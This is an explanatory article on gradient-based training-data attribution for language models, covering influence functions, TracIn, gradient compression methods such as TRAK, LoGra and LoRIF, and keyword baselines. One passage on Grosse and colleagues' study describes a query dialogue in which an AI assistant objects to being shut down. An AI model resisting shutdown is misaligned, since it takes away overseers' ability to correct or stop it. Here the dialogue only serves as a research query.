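# Gradient-based training-data attribution: topical resemblance and specific influence

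## What attribution asks, and how resemblance can stand in for influence

Training-data attribution gives each example in a model's training data a score for its contribution to a particular output or behaviour. The query is the output being traced, usually a prompt together with its answer. Researchers use the scores to find mislabelled examples, choose training data for a task, and explain why a language model produced a particular sentence. The methods that scale to large language models mostly compare gradients, which describe how a piece of text would shift the model's parameters during training. A high score should mean that the example changed the output, but it may mean only that the example and the query share a subject, wording or layout.

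In work on language models, "attribution" can also mean the search for sources that support a statement. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this corroborative attribution and distinguishes it from contributive attribution, the search for the training data that led the model to make the statement. Training-data attribution is contributive. A page can support an answer without having played any part in producing it.

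Take a language model that answers a multiple-choice question on Marie Curie's place of birth. The options are Paris, Warsaw and Vienna, and the model picks Warsaw, correctly. Its training data included these four documents, among a great many others:

- the statement, an encyclopaedia sentence that gives Warsaw as Marie Curie's birthplace;
- the biography, a long page on her research in Paris and her Nobel prizes, with nothing on where she was born;
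- the Einstein page, which gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Ulm;
- the quiz, a set of multiple-choice questions about rivers.

### The counterfactual question

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, frame attribution as a counterfactual question: how would the model's predictions change if a given training point had been missing? An obvious way to answer this for the Curie query is leave-one-out retraining. We delete the statement, retrain the model from scratch on everything else, and compare the probability of "Warsaw" before and after. We then restore the statement, delete the biography, and continue through the corpus in the same way.

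Nobody can retrain a large language model once for every passage in its training data, leaving out a different passage each time. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) traces facts in a model of 8 billion parameters with a training corpus of 365 million passages, and notes that pretraining a language model even once is expensive. Leaving out each passage in turn would take 365 million more runs. Even at one hour per run, far less than pretraining takes, running them one after another would take about 42,000 years.

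Even with enough computing power to retrain the model without a given passage, the effect can easily be lost in noise. One passage in 365 million has a tiny effect, and two training runs on identical data already differ by chance, for instance in the order of the examples. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* that when the training data contains several near-copies of an example, deleting one will probably change nothing, even if the copies together account for the output. This probably applies to a fact as widely repeated as Curie's birthplace.

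### From one training step to a dot product

Gradient-based attribution avoids retraining by starting from what a single training step does. A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. For language models, the loss is normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the text, so a model that gives the answer "Warsaw" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on it, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. The per-example gradient is the derivative of the loss on one example with respect to the model's parameters. Its entry for each parameter is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases.

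In plain gradient descent, a training step on an example z subtracts a small multiple η of its gradient from the parameters θ, where η is the learning rate:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(z)

The loss on the query q changes as well, since the model uses the same parameters for both texts. For a small step the change is approximately the dot product of the query's gradient with the move, that is, the sum of their entry-by-entry products:

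L(q, θ′) − L(q, θ) ≈ ∇L(q) · (θ′ − θ) = −η ∇L(q) · ∇L(z)

So training on z should lower the query loss if the dot product of the two gradients is positive and raise it if the dot product is negative.

A model with two parameters can illustrate this. Suppose the first parameter governs multiple-choice layout, the second governs the link between Curie and Warsaw, and the step size η is 0.1. Real models do not divide their parameters so neatly. If the query's gradient is (2, 1) and the statement's is (0, 5), a step on the statement moves the parameters by (0, −0.5), and the predicted change in query loss is 2 × 0 + 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The biography, which mentions Paris repeatedly, might have the gradient (0, −1). Its dot product with the query's gradient is −1, so a step on it should raise the query loss by 0.1.

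If the quiz about rivers has the gradient (3, 0), its dot product with the query is 6, compared with 5 for the statement, so the quiz ranks first. A step on the quiz really would lower the query loss by about 0.6, because the model would get better at multiple-choice questions in general. But any other quiz would lower it as much, so this one doesn't show where the model learned Curie's birthplace.

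Garima and colleagues built TracIn on the one-step argument. In its ideal form, TracIn adds up the drop in query loss over every training step that used a given example. Summed over all examples, these contributions equal the total drop in query loss over training. Replaying every step is impractical, so the working version takes the dot product at a few saved checkpoints, multiplies each by the learning rate and adds the results. Examples with positive scores are the query's proponents, and those with negative scores are its opponents.

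The approximation works well for a single step. In a network of 240,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual change in loss. However, the model was small, and the test covered one step at a time, so it doesn't show how much of the change remains after the thousands of steps that follow.

### The influence function

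Koh and Liang's method starts from the finished model instead. They took influence functions, an older technique from robust statistics, and applied them to modern machine learning. Suppose that training has found the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over n examples, and give the example z a little extra weight ε. The minimum shifts. At the new minimum the gradient of the reweighted loss is again zero, and differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

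dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Deleting z amounts to setting ε to −1/n. The chain rule then gives the effect of the deletion on the query:

L(q) without z − L(q) with z ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The product of the query gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training gradient is the influence score. With this choice of sign, a positive score means that the example helped the query. (Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front, because they track the effect of adding weight.)

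The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The training gradient gives the direction and strength of the example's pull on the parameters, and the pull is weak if the model already predicts the example well. The inverse Hessian converts the pull into a shift in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. The parameters move less in directions where moving would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the data. The query gradient then converts the shift into a change in query loss. If H is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the gradient dot product. In the two-parameter model, a curvature of 4 along the layout axis and 1 along the Curie axis would cut the quiz's score from 6 to 1.5 and leave the statement's at 5.

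The exact Hessian of a model with billions of parameters is too large to compute, because its number of entries is the square of the number of parameters. Practical methods replace it with a matrix that is easier to compute, and many also compress the gradients before comparing them.

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it, and neural networks generally satisfy neither assumption. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining and found close agreement for logistic regression but poor agreement for multilayer networks. They attributed most of the gap to the two methods measuring different things. The formula estimates the effect of removing an example while keeping the parameters and predictions near those of the trained model,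 whereas retraining from scratch can reach a very different solution.

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, derive both the dot product and the influence function as approximations to further training of the final model with one example left out. In their experiments, dot-product methods sometimes matched this further training well at first but less well as it continued. Influence functions were steadier but never as accurate as the dot-product methods at their best. It therefore seems safest to treat either score as an estimate of a local effect around the trained model. It is a weaker guide to what would have happened in a different training run.

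### Three kinds of resemblance

A document can also resemble a query in ways that have no necessary connection with its effect. Topical resemblance means that the two are about the same subject. Lexical resemblance means that they share words. Format resemblance means that they share a form, such as multiple choice, whatever their subject. The Curie documents mix these:

| Document | Subject | Words shared with the query | Same format as the query? | Contains the answer? |
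|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Curie's birthplace | Marie, Curie, born, Warsaw | No | Yes |
| Biography | Curie's career | Marie, Curie, Paris | No | No |
| Einstein page | Another person's birthplace | born | No | No |
| Quiz | Rivers | Hardly any | Yes | No |

Most people hope attribution will measure specific influence, which is an example's effect on the queried output beyond what another example of the same topic and form would have had. Suppose deleting the statement lowered the probability of "Warsaw" by five percentage points, and deleting an encyclopaedia sentence about Curie's marriage lowered it by four. Only one point would then be specific to the statement, because the other four would come from its being an encyclopaedia sentence about Curie.

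In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) similarly sort the training sentences that influence methods return for factual queries into those that contain both entities of the fact (Curie and Warsaw), those that contain one of them, and those that contain the wording of the relation and at most one of the entities. They warn that a high score can come from a feature of the example that merely occurs alongside the property of interest.

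A training example can closely resemble a query and still make the model's prediction on it worse. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and picked a test image of a 7. Many of the training 7s were harmful, meaning that removing them would lower the loss on that image, and comparing pixels did not identify them. The biography could well be harmful for the Curie query in the same way, since nearly every paragraph links her name with the wrong option.

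### Why a plausible list proves little

Resemblance and influence are correlated, because training on text similar to an output often makes that output more likely. A good measure of influence would probably return several pages about Marie Curie for the Curie query, but so would a keyword search. A list of such pages therefore does little to show whether a method has found influence or only resemblance.

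The best-known demonstration on large models has this difficulty. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used as their query a dialogue in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 training sequences ranked most influential all shared short strings of words with the query but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was a news item about a coalition government with no right to "continue existing". In a model with 52 billion parameters, the top sequences shared few words with the query but resembled it in theme. The highest-ranked was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's crew says goodbye to its computer.

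The larger model's list is much more persuasive to a reader, and it may well reflect a real difference in how the two models generalise. But a shared theme is still a resemblance, which does not by itself establish influence. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the local response that Bae and colleagues had described, and left open how well that response captures what happens in training.

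Single results can be just as hard to interpret. When Chang and colleagues looked for the training passages behind a model's correct answer that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top result was a profile of a different Alemayehu, a professor of political science in California. They suggest that for obscure people, a model may guess from statistical associations between names and nationalities. If so, the profile contributed to the answer, but a method that simply rewarded a shared rare name would also have returned it.

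### Baselines that use resemblance alone

Researchers therefore compare attribution methods with rankings that don't estimate influence, usually BM25, a standard keyword-search score. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) describes how BM25 applies to attribution. It treats the query, including its answer, as an unordered bag of words and scores each document by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rarer words. "Curie" and "Warsaw" count for a lot and "in" for almost nothing, so the statement would rank near the top. BM25 needs no access to the model and would give the same ranking for a model that had not been trained on any of the documents.

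The other common baseline is embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. Akyürek and colleagues took embeddings from the language model's own hidden layers, averaged them over the positions in the text, and scored each pair of texts by the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. Chang and colleagues used Gecko, a separate embedding model. Unlike BM25, embeddings can match a paraphrase that shares no words with the query. But the score doesn't measure how training on the document would change the loss, even when the embeddings come from the model under study.

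Some public tools deliberately look only for lexical resemblance. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that takes seconds to find verbatim matches between the output of the OLMo language models and their full training data. Its modest stated aim is to help people explore where a model may have learned certain word sequences.

Chang and colleagues also measured the influence of sentences retrieved by such baselines, which don't select for influence. For each of 5,415 facts, they retrieved ten sentences from a pool of 19.6 million, gave the trained 8-billion-parameter model one training step on each sentence separately, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. Sentences chosen by BM25 raised that probability by 0.41% on average, compared with 0.31% for Gecko and 0.90% for TrackStar, the researchers' gradient-based method.

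Keyword search thus got a little under half the effect of the gradient method without using the model. The comparison probably favors TrackStar somewhat, because it measures the effect of one more training step, which is very nearly what a gradient dot product approximates. Deleting the sentences and retraining the model would be a more neutral test, but this was not feasible for Chang and colleagues at this scale.

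## How per-example gradients are compressed

Comparing a query's gradient with those of a whole corpus requires one number per parameter for every training example. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Storing one for each of the 365 million passages that Chang and colleagues searched would take about 5.8 billion gigabytes.

Most large-scale methods compute each training gradient once, compress it, and store the result. For a new query, they compute one more gradient, compress it in the same way, and compare it with the stored ones. Recomputing the training gradients for every query would mean running the model over the whole corpus each time. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn et al., 2024) puts the cost of this at roughly that of one pass of training, which often exceeds a million dollars when pretraining a large language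 model.

Papers on attribution use the words "low-rank" and "projected" for at least four different ways of doing this:

- Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, multiply the gradient of the whole model by a random matrix, which leaves a much shorter vector.
- Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, take the gradient of a small set of added parameters, called LoRA adapters, and apply a random projection to that.
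- Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, projects the gradient of each layer separately, with one small matrix on either side.
- Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, take the matrices that LoGra produces and approximate each of them by a product of two thinner ones.

"Low-rank" describes the adapters in LESS and the stored gradients in LoRIF, so two methods called low-rank may discard quite different information.

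### Random projection of the whole gradient

TRAK treats the gradient g as one long list of p numbers. Park and colleagues draw a matrix P of random numbers, with k rows and p columns, and (apart from a scaling factor) keep only

g′ = P g / √k

The projection dimension k is far smaller than p. Each kept value is a random mixture of all p entries, so no kept value stands for a particular parameter. The same matrix compresses the query's gradient, and the dot product of the two short vectors estimates the dot product of the two long ones. (Park and colleagues use the gradient of the log-odds of the correct answer. For a classifier this is the loss gradient multiplied by a negative number.)

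The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 justifies this compression. For n vectors and a tolerance ε, if k is at least some constant times log(n)/ε², a random projection to k values will, with high probability, change every distance between two of the vectors by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The required k does not depend on the original length p, so a gradient with 8 billion entries needs no more values than one with 8 million. It grows only logarithmically with the number of examples, n.

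Hu, Melkonian and colleagues (2025) caution in *GraSS* that the lemma covers distances between the gradients themselves, but doesn't fully justify comparing gradients after they are multiplied by an inverted curvature matrix, as influence functions require.

A projection that preserves distances also preserves dot products, but only up to an absolute error. When gradients are scaled to length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, and the error is on the order of ε whether the true cosine is 0.5 or 0.005.

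When the entries of P come from a normal distribution with variance 1, the typical error for two unit gradients u and v at right angles is 1/√k. After the division by √k, each row of P turns u and v into two random numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1/k. They are independent because u and v are at right angles, so their product has mean 0 and variance 1/k². The dot product of the compressed gradients is the sum of k such products, so its variance is 1/k and its standard deviation is 1/√k. With k = 4,096 this is 1/64, or about 0.016, and halving it takes four times as many values.

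Suppose the Curie query had a cosine of 0.30 with the quiz about rivers and 0.02 with the statement that gives her birthplace. After projection to 4,096 values, the quiz would still score close to 0.30, but the statement could easily score 0.00 or 0.04. If there were also a million unrelated pages whose gradients were at right angles to the query's and to one another, about 100,000 of them would score above 0.02 by chance, and only about one would score above 0.074. The quiz would therefore stay near the top of the ranking, while the statement would fall far down it.

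Random projection therefore loses weak similarities before strong ones. This follows from a calculation about random matrices with invented cosines, which does not show whether a shared topic or format produces stronger similarities than a specific fact. If the fact produced the larger cosine, the projection would lose the similarity from format first. When the shared format does dominate a query's gradient, a small projection dimension makes the weaker signal from the fact harder to recover.

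A dense random matrix also takes a lot of memory and computation. For 8 billion parameters and 4,096 kept values, it has about 33 trillion entries, and projecting a single gradient takes as many multiplications. Park and colleagues' TRAK software avoids storing the whole matrix, but it still ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU when Choe and colleagues tried it on models with more than a billion parameters.

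TRAK did well on smaller models. Park and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and on BERT, an early language model. It predicted the outputs of retrained models about as accurately as datamodels, a method that fits its scores to thousands of retrained models, and on average it used less than a hundredth of the computation. These results aren't due to the projection alone, because TRAK also applies a curvature correction and averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data.

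### Gradients of LoRA adapters

LESS starts with a smaller gradient by fine-tuning the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weight matrices fixed. LoRA adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W and trains only A and B. In Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, the gradient of these added matrices is less than 2% of the size of the model.

Xia and colleagues fine-tune the adapters on a random 5% of the candidate training data for four epochs and save a checkpoint after each. At every checkpoint they compute the adapter gradient of each candidate example and project it to 8,192 values with a matrix of random +1s and −1s. For their roughly 270,000 examples and four checkpoints, the projected gradients total about 8.8 billion values, or 18 gigabytes at two bytes each.

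For the training examples, LESS replaces the plain gradient with the step that Adam would take. Adam, the optimiser normally used for fine-tuning language models, rescales each parameter's step according to the size of recent gradients. This rescaling has to come before the projection, because the projection mixes the parameters together. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) restates the final score as the cosine between the projected query gradient and the projected training step, weighted by the learning rate and summed over the checkpoints. Xia and colleagues built this score to choose fine-tuning data for a particular task, so their tests focus more on the fine-tuned model's performance than on the source of any one answer.

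The two compressions in LESS lose information in different ways. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full matrix W, the chain rule gives G Aᵀ as the gradient for B and Bᵀ G as the gradient for A. An adapter gradient is therefore already a projection of the full gradient, through matrices learned in the short training run. Any part of G that both products set to zero is lost before the random projection, so the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma gives no guarantee about it. Choe and colleagues add that adapter-based methods apply only to fine-tuning, so they can't be used to find where a model learned a fact in pretraining.

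### Projecting each layer from both sides

LoGra can handle pretraining data because it works on the gradients of the model's own layers. Most of the parameters in a language model belong to linear layers, each of which multiplies an input vector by a weight matrix. The model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At token t a linear layer computes

yₜ = W xₜ

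where the input vector xₜ is the layer's activation. To find the gradient, the standard backpropagation algorithm works backwards through the model and gives, for each layer, the derivative of the loss with respect to its output yₜ. Call this vector the output gradient δₜ.

The weight in row a and column b of W multiplies entry b of the input and adds the result to entry a of the output. By the chain rule, token t contributes δₜ,ₐ xₜ,ᵦ to that weight's derivative (with b as the second index of x). All tokens pass through the same weights, so their contributions add up. For the whole matrix this gives

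∇L = Σₜ δₜ xₜᵀ

Each term is an outer product, a table of the products of every entry in one vector with every entry in the other. If the output gradient is (2, −1) and the activation is (3, 1), the first row of the table is (6, 2) and the second is (−3, −1). In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the table has 16.8 million entries, but for a single token they can all be computed from the 8,192 numbers in the two vectors.

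Choe and colleagues put a small matrix on either side of this gradient. Let Pₒ and Pᵢ each have 64 rows and 4,096 columns. Then

Pₒ (Σₜ δₜ xₜᵀ) Pᵢᵀ = Σₜ (Pₒ δₜ)(Pᵢ xₜ)ᵀ

Both sides give the same 64 by 64 matrix. Computing the left-hand side requires the full gradient, which has 16.8 million entries. LoGra computes the right-hand side without building the full gradient, by shortening each token's two vectors to 64 values each, taking their outer product, and summing the results over all tokens.

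LoGra shrinks the projection matrices even more than it shrinks the gradients. A dense random projection of this one layer to 4,096 values would need a matrix of 69 billion entries, or 275 gigabytes at four bytes each. LoGra's two matrices have 524,288 entries in total, or about 2 megabytes. For a whole model of 8 billion parameters, Choe and colleagues report about 128 terabytes for a dense projection and 1 gigabyte for LoGra.

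LoGra adds a small side path to each layer. The side path multiplies the activation by Pᵢ, then by a 64 by 64 matrix of zeros, then by the transpose of Pₒ. The zeros leave the layer's output unchanged, and the gradient with respect to the zero matrix is exactly the projected gradient. The side path has the same structure as a LoRA adapter but is not trained.

The two-sided structure makes the projection noisier. If two texts of one token each have the same output gradient and activations at right angles, their full gradients are also at right angles, so the true cosine is 0. After a random two-sided projection, the error is roughly that of projecting the activations alone to 64 values, which is 1/√64, or 0.125. An unstructured projection to 4,096 values would have an error of 0.016. These figures, too, are only calculated. Longer texts and the sum over many layers, each with its own random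 matrices, should average out much of the noise.

The matrices also don't have to be random. Choe and colleagues tried projecting onto the directions in which activations and output gradients are largest across the training data, a form of principal component analysis. This beat random matrices on two image benchmarks but did worse for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, possibly because their version was designed for a simpler kind of network. They used random matrices for their large language models. Because the principal-component projection favours what many training examples have in common, it might be better for finding broad patterns than for finding the source of one rare fact, though the benchmark results don't establish this.

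### What LoGra costs and how well it works

Choe and colleagues used LoGra to compress the gradients of Llama3-8B-Instruct on a billion tokens of web text. The compressed gradients took up 3.5 terabytes, or 3.5 kilobytes per token. At the reported speed of 4,696 tokens per second, one GPU needs about 59 hours to produce them.

Queries are then fast, with the GPU scoring 79,000 pairs of query and training example per second, compared with 12 for EK-FAC, the influence-function method of Grosse and colleagues. EK-FAC does not store training gradients, so it has to recompute them for each batch of queries. Choe and colleagues estimate that it would need 11,300 GPU hours to trace 256 queries through the same billion tokens.

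Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, measured LoGra separately on Pythia-410M, a much smaller model. They kept 1,024 values per example, which took 170 gigabytes for 1% of the Pile, a pretraining corpus. LoGra processed 42 examples per second when building this store. Their own method processed 668 per second, mainly because it saves gradient information while the model trains, which avoids another pass over the data. Because it needs access during training, it is unsuitable for a model that someone else has already trained.

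LoGra's accuracy is harder to establish than its speed because testing accuracy requires repeated retraining. Choe and colleagues therefore used three small benchmarks, two with image datasets and one with GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. LoGra predicted the effects of changing the training data slightly less well than EK-FAC but clearly better than plain gradient dot products.

They could not do the same for the 8-billion-parameter model, where the evidence is that most of the top-ranked texts resembled the model's output in meaning, style or wording. For an output about a product for manipulating dreams, the top result was a scientific article on inducing lucid dreams. The resemblance was weaker for Pythia-1.4B. One of several reasons Choe and colleagues suggest is that influential texts may help in ways people can't readily see. If so, we can learn little about the compression from how plausible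 a list looks.

### Storing low-rank factors

Even at one 64 by 64 matrix per layer, the gradients for millions of examples take up a lot of disk space. Li and colleagues found that LoGra spent about 96% of its query time loading stored gradients from disk, so search speed depends largely on how much data is stored.

Their method, LoRIF, shrinks each stored matrix further. A matrix has rank 1 if it is a single outer product. The projected gradient of a text is a sum of outer products, one for each token, and its rank is usually higher. LoRIF replaces the sum with the one outer product u vᵀ that comes closest to it, and stores only u and v. For the example layer the sizes are now:

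| What a method stores for one layer and one example | Number of values |
|---|---|
| Full gradient, 4,096 by 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
| LoGra's projected gradient, 64 by 64 | 4,096 |
| LoRIF's rank-1 factors, 64 + 64 | 128 |

An approximation of rank c adds up c outer products and stores 128 × c values.

Wang and colleagues describe a related idea, which is to store the activation and the output gradient instead of their product. This involves no approximation beyond the projection. It works well for data without a sequence, such as images, where each example has one pair of vectors per layer. In text, every token has its own pair. With 64 values in each vector, a text of 32 tokens needs 4,096 numbers, as many as the projected gradient, and longer texts need more.

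Compression to rank 1 discards much of each projected gradient. Li and colleagues measured the share of the gradient's energy (the sum of its squared entries) that survived. It was 30% to 38% in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), depending on the type of layer, and almost the same in OLMo-3-7B (7 billion). In Apertus-70B (70 billion), it was 55% to 74%, but the models also differ in architecture and data, so size may not be the reason.

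The cut lowers accuracy if nothing else changes. Li and colleagues measured accuracy for GPT-2 small with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between an attribution method's predictions and the outputs of retrained models. At one large projection dimension, moving to rank 1 lowered the LDS from 0.353 to 0.207 and storage from 2,298 to 17 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 1.07 gigabytes).

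LoRIF makes up for this by using the saved space for a larger projection. A 512 by 512 projected gradient has 262,144 entries, but its rank-1 factors take 1,024 values, a quarter of what LoGra needs for a 64 by 64 matrix. LoRIF also compresses the curvature matrix, which would otherwise not fit in GPU memory at these dimensions.

For the two larger models, repeated retraining was out of reach. Li and colleagues instead gave the model one training step on the top-ranked examples together and measured the rise in the probability of the query's text. The main comparisons came out as follows:

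| Model and measure | Method | Score | Storage (GiB) | Time to score all queries (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, LDS | LoGra | 0.312 | 575 | 211 |
| | LoRIF, rank 32 | 0.343 | 511 | 287 |
| | LoGra | 0.214 | 144 | 56 |
| | LoRIF, rank 1 | 0.207 | 17 | 26 |
| OLMo-3-7B, one training step | LoGra | 0.55% | 1,639 | 782 |
| | LoRIF, rank 1 | 0.50% | 81 | 36 |
| | LoRIF, rank 1, larger projection | 0.99% | 647 | 470 |
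| Apertus-70B, one training step | LoGra | 0.18% | 1,815 | 1,088 |
| | LoRIF, rank 1 | 0.39% | 1,335 | 844 |

On GPT-2 small, LoRIF roughly matched LoGra with a ninth of the storage. On OLMo-3-7B, it scored slightly lower than LoGra with a twentieth of the storage, and almost twice as high with less than half the storage. EK-FAC was more accurate than either method on GPT-2 small, with an LDS of 0.394, but it took 20 hours to answer queries that LoRIF answered in under five minutes.

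Like the similar test in Chang and colleagues' work, the one-step scores probably favour methods that compare gradients. Li and colleagues also ran a more direct test, a small retraining experiment. They removed 50 examples from a set of 1,024, one at a time, and retrained GPT-2 small with 50 random seeds. The correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra, so the factors don't seem to make predictions worse there, although the experiment was tiny for language-model training.

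Each fourfold increase in the number of values LoGra kept (the projection dimension) raised its LDS on GPT-2 small, from 0.137 to 0.214 and then to 0.312. This fits the earlier calculation that keeping more values reduces the noise in each dot product. But less noise can't fully explain the improvement, because plain dot products at the largest of these sizes reached an LDS of only 0.058. Most of the benefit therefore appeared only in combination with the curvature correction.

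Li and colleagues also had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate the relevance of each method's top result for 1,000 queries from 1 to 5. For OLMo-3-7B, the average was 3.0 for LoRIF and 2.5 for LoGra, and more than half of the pairs were tied. The ratings suggest that LoRIF's results would look more sensible to a person, but they measure resemblance, not influence.

Rank-1 factors could also introduce a systematic error. A random projection disturbs strong and weak parts of a gradient regardless of what they represent, whereas a rank-1 approximation drops the weaker patterns within each example. If a long page mentions Curie's birthplace in one sentence and discusses her research in the rest, the strongest pattern may come almost entirely from the research, and the stored factors would then contain very little information about her birthplace. Scores averaged over many queries don't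 show how often this happens.

Compression still requires a first pass over the training data. Building the store for OLMo-3-7B took about 70 hours on one GPU for 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, and building the one for Apertus-70B took 180 to 200 hours on two GPUs for 3.8 million. Both datasets are far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

### Dropping entries instead of mixing them

All the projections so far mix many entries of the gradient. Hu and colleagues start by observing that many entries of a single example's gradient are zero. Some common activation functions set negative values to zero, which makes the corresponding parts of that example's gradient zero too. Averaging over a batch hides this because different examples have zeros in different places.

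The GraSS method takes advantage of the zeros in two stages. First, a mask keeps only some of the gradient's entries. The mask can be random, or an optimisation can choose it so that dot products between the remaining entries track those between full gradients. A sparse random projection then compresses what is left. Each entry contributes, with a random sign, to just one of the k kept values, rather than to all k as in a dense projection. The amount of computation therefore doesn't grow with k, and zeros require none.

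FactGraSS, a variant for linear layers, avoids forming the full gradient, as LoGra does. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it compressed gradients up to 2.65 times as fast as LoGra. Hu and colleagues report that attribution quality stayed competitive on standard measures. The speed-up matters for large corpora, but it applies only to compressing the gradients, not to computing them.

TRAK and GraSS both assume that a good compression should reproduce the full gradient. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) questioned that assumption. They used a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 988 of its fine-tuning examples, each a prompt with an answer. GPT-4o-mini paraphrased every example. For each paraphrase, BM25 picked five candidates from the fine-tuning examples, always including the original. They then tested whether the original's gradient, among the five, had the highest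 cosine similarity to the paraphrase's gradient. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

The full gradient identified the original in 99.3% of cases. Hinterleitner and colleagues then looked for a better subset of the model's 113 weight matrices by starting with none and repeatedly adding the one that most improved accuracy. A subset with less than 5% of the parameters reached 99.8%, or about five more correct examples than the full gradient.

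The methods differed more clearly in a harder version of the test, where the query kept the paraphrased prompt but the fine-tuned model wrote a new answer. Accuracy with the full gradient fell to 21.8%, barely above chance, while the best subset reached about 36%. Some parts of the gradient evidently helped to identify the original while others hindered it, and comparing the whole gradient gave weight to both.

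With 1% as many values as the model has parameters, random projection reproduced the full gradient's similarity scores almost perfectly on the paraphrases, as expected from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, but the selected subset was better at finding the originals. For this model, 1% is 12 million values, which gives a calculated error of only about 0.0003. LESS keeps 8,192 values, so the experiment doesn't show how well projections work at the sizes researchers commonly use.

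Selection was also much faster. Computing the dot products for every weight matrix took about 4 hours and the search took a few more minutes, while the 1% projection took about 158 hours and a 5% projection about 765. Part of the gap arose because the researchers lacked disk space and had to recompute gradients. They estimate that with enough space, the two projections would still have taken over 300 hours in total.

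The gain in accuracy may be smaller than it looks, because the search chose weight matrices by their accuracy on the same kind of query, and apparently the same queries, that the comparison then used. A search that repeatedly picks the best of many options can accumulate choices that scored well by chance, even though sampling noise in a single comparison would not explain a rise from 22% to 36%. With 988 queries, that noise shifts an accuracy near 20% by about 1.3 percentage points. Testing on new queries would show how much of the improvement remains.

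The harder test may also fail to measure influence in some cases. Hinterleitner and colleagues argue that a method can't rank influence reliably if it can't rank the original above similar examples. This is persuasive for the paraphrases, where the query says the same thing as the original. When the model writes its own answer, however, other fine-tuning examples or its pretraining may have influenced it more than the original did. A low score could then mean either that the method failed to identify the true source or that the original wasn't the true source, and only retraining without the original could show which.

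## What makes two gradients similar

Compression can only keep or lose similarities that the full gradients have. For a single linear layer, a short calculation separates the similarity between two gradients into two parts.

### Two factors for every pair of tokens

Each token adds one outer product δxᵀ to a linear layer's gradient, where x is the activation that enters the layer at that token and δ is the output gradient. Take one token from a training example, with vectors δ and x, and one from the query, with vectors δ′ and x′. To find the dot product of their two tables, we multiply matching entries and add up the results:

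Σₐ Σᵦ (δₐ xᵦ)(δ′ₐ x′ᵦ) = (Σₐ δₐ δ′ₐ)(Σᵦ xᵦ x′ᵦ) = (δ · δ′)(x · x′)

The token in the earlier example, with output gradient (2, −1) and activation (3, 1), had a gradient with rows (6, 2) and (−3, −1). A second token, with output gradient (1, 0) and activation (2, −1), has a gradient with rows (2, −1) and (0, 0). Multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients and adding the results gives 12 − 2 = 10. The dot product of the output gradients is 2 and that of the activations is 5, and their product is also 10.

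Since each text's gradient is a sum over its tokens, the dot product for two whole texts is a sum over all pairs of tokens, one from each text:

∇L(z) · ∇L(q) = Σₜ Σₛ (xₜ · x′ₛ)(δₜ · δ′ₛ)

Every pair contributes its activation similarity multiplied by its output-gradient similarity. The score for the whole model adds up these sums over all layers.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) uses this identity to save memory. For two texts of T tokens, the method fills one T by T table with activation similarities and another with output-gradient similarities, without forming either text's weight gradient. This takes less memory when 2T² is less than the number of weights in the layer. For a 4,096 by 4,096 layer, the limit is 2,896 tokens per text. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) calls the first factor "activation correlation", and *Layer-Aware Influence for Online Data Valuation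 Estimation* (2025) describes the two factors as similarity in embedding space and similarity in gradient space.

The activation at a token depends on the text up to that point, so the first factor is large when the two contexts are similar in subject, wording or layout. The second factor is large when the two tokens require similar corrections to the layer's output.

In the last layer, which produces the probabilities for the next token, the output gradient is the list of predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the entry for the token that actually came next. So the second factor in this layer measures whether the model made similar errors at the two tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the product of these two factors as a practical estimate of how training on one token affects another, and leaves out a further term that takes more computation.

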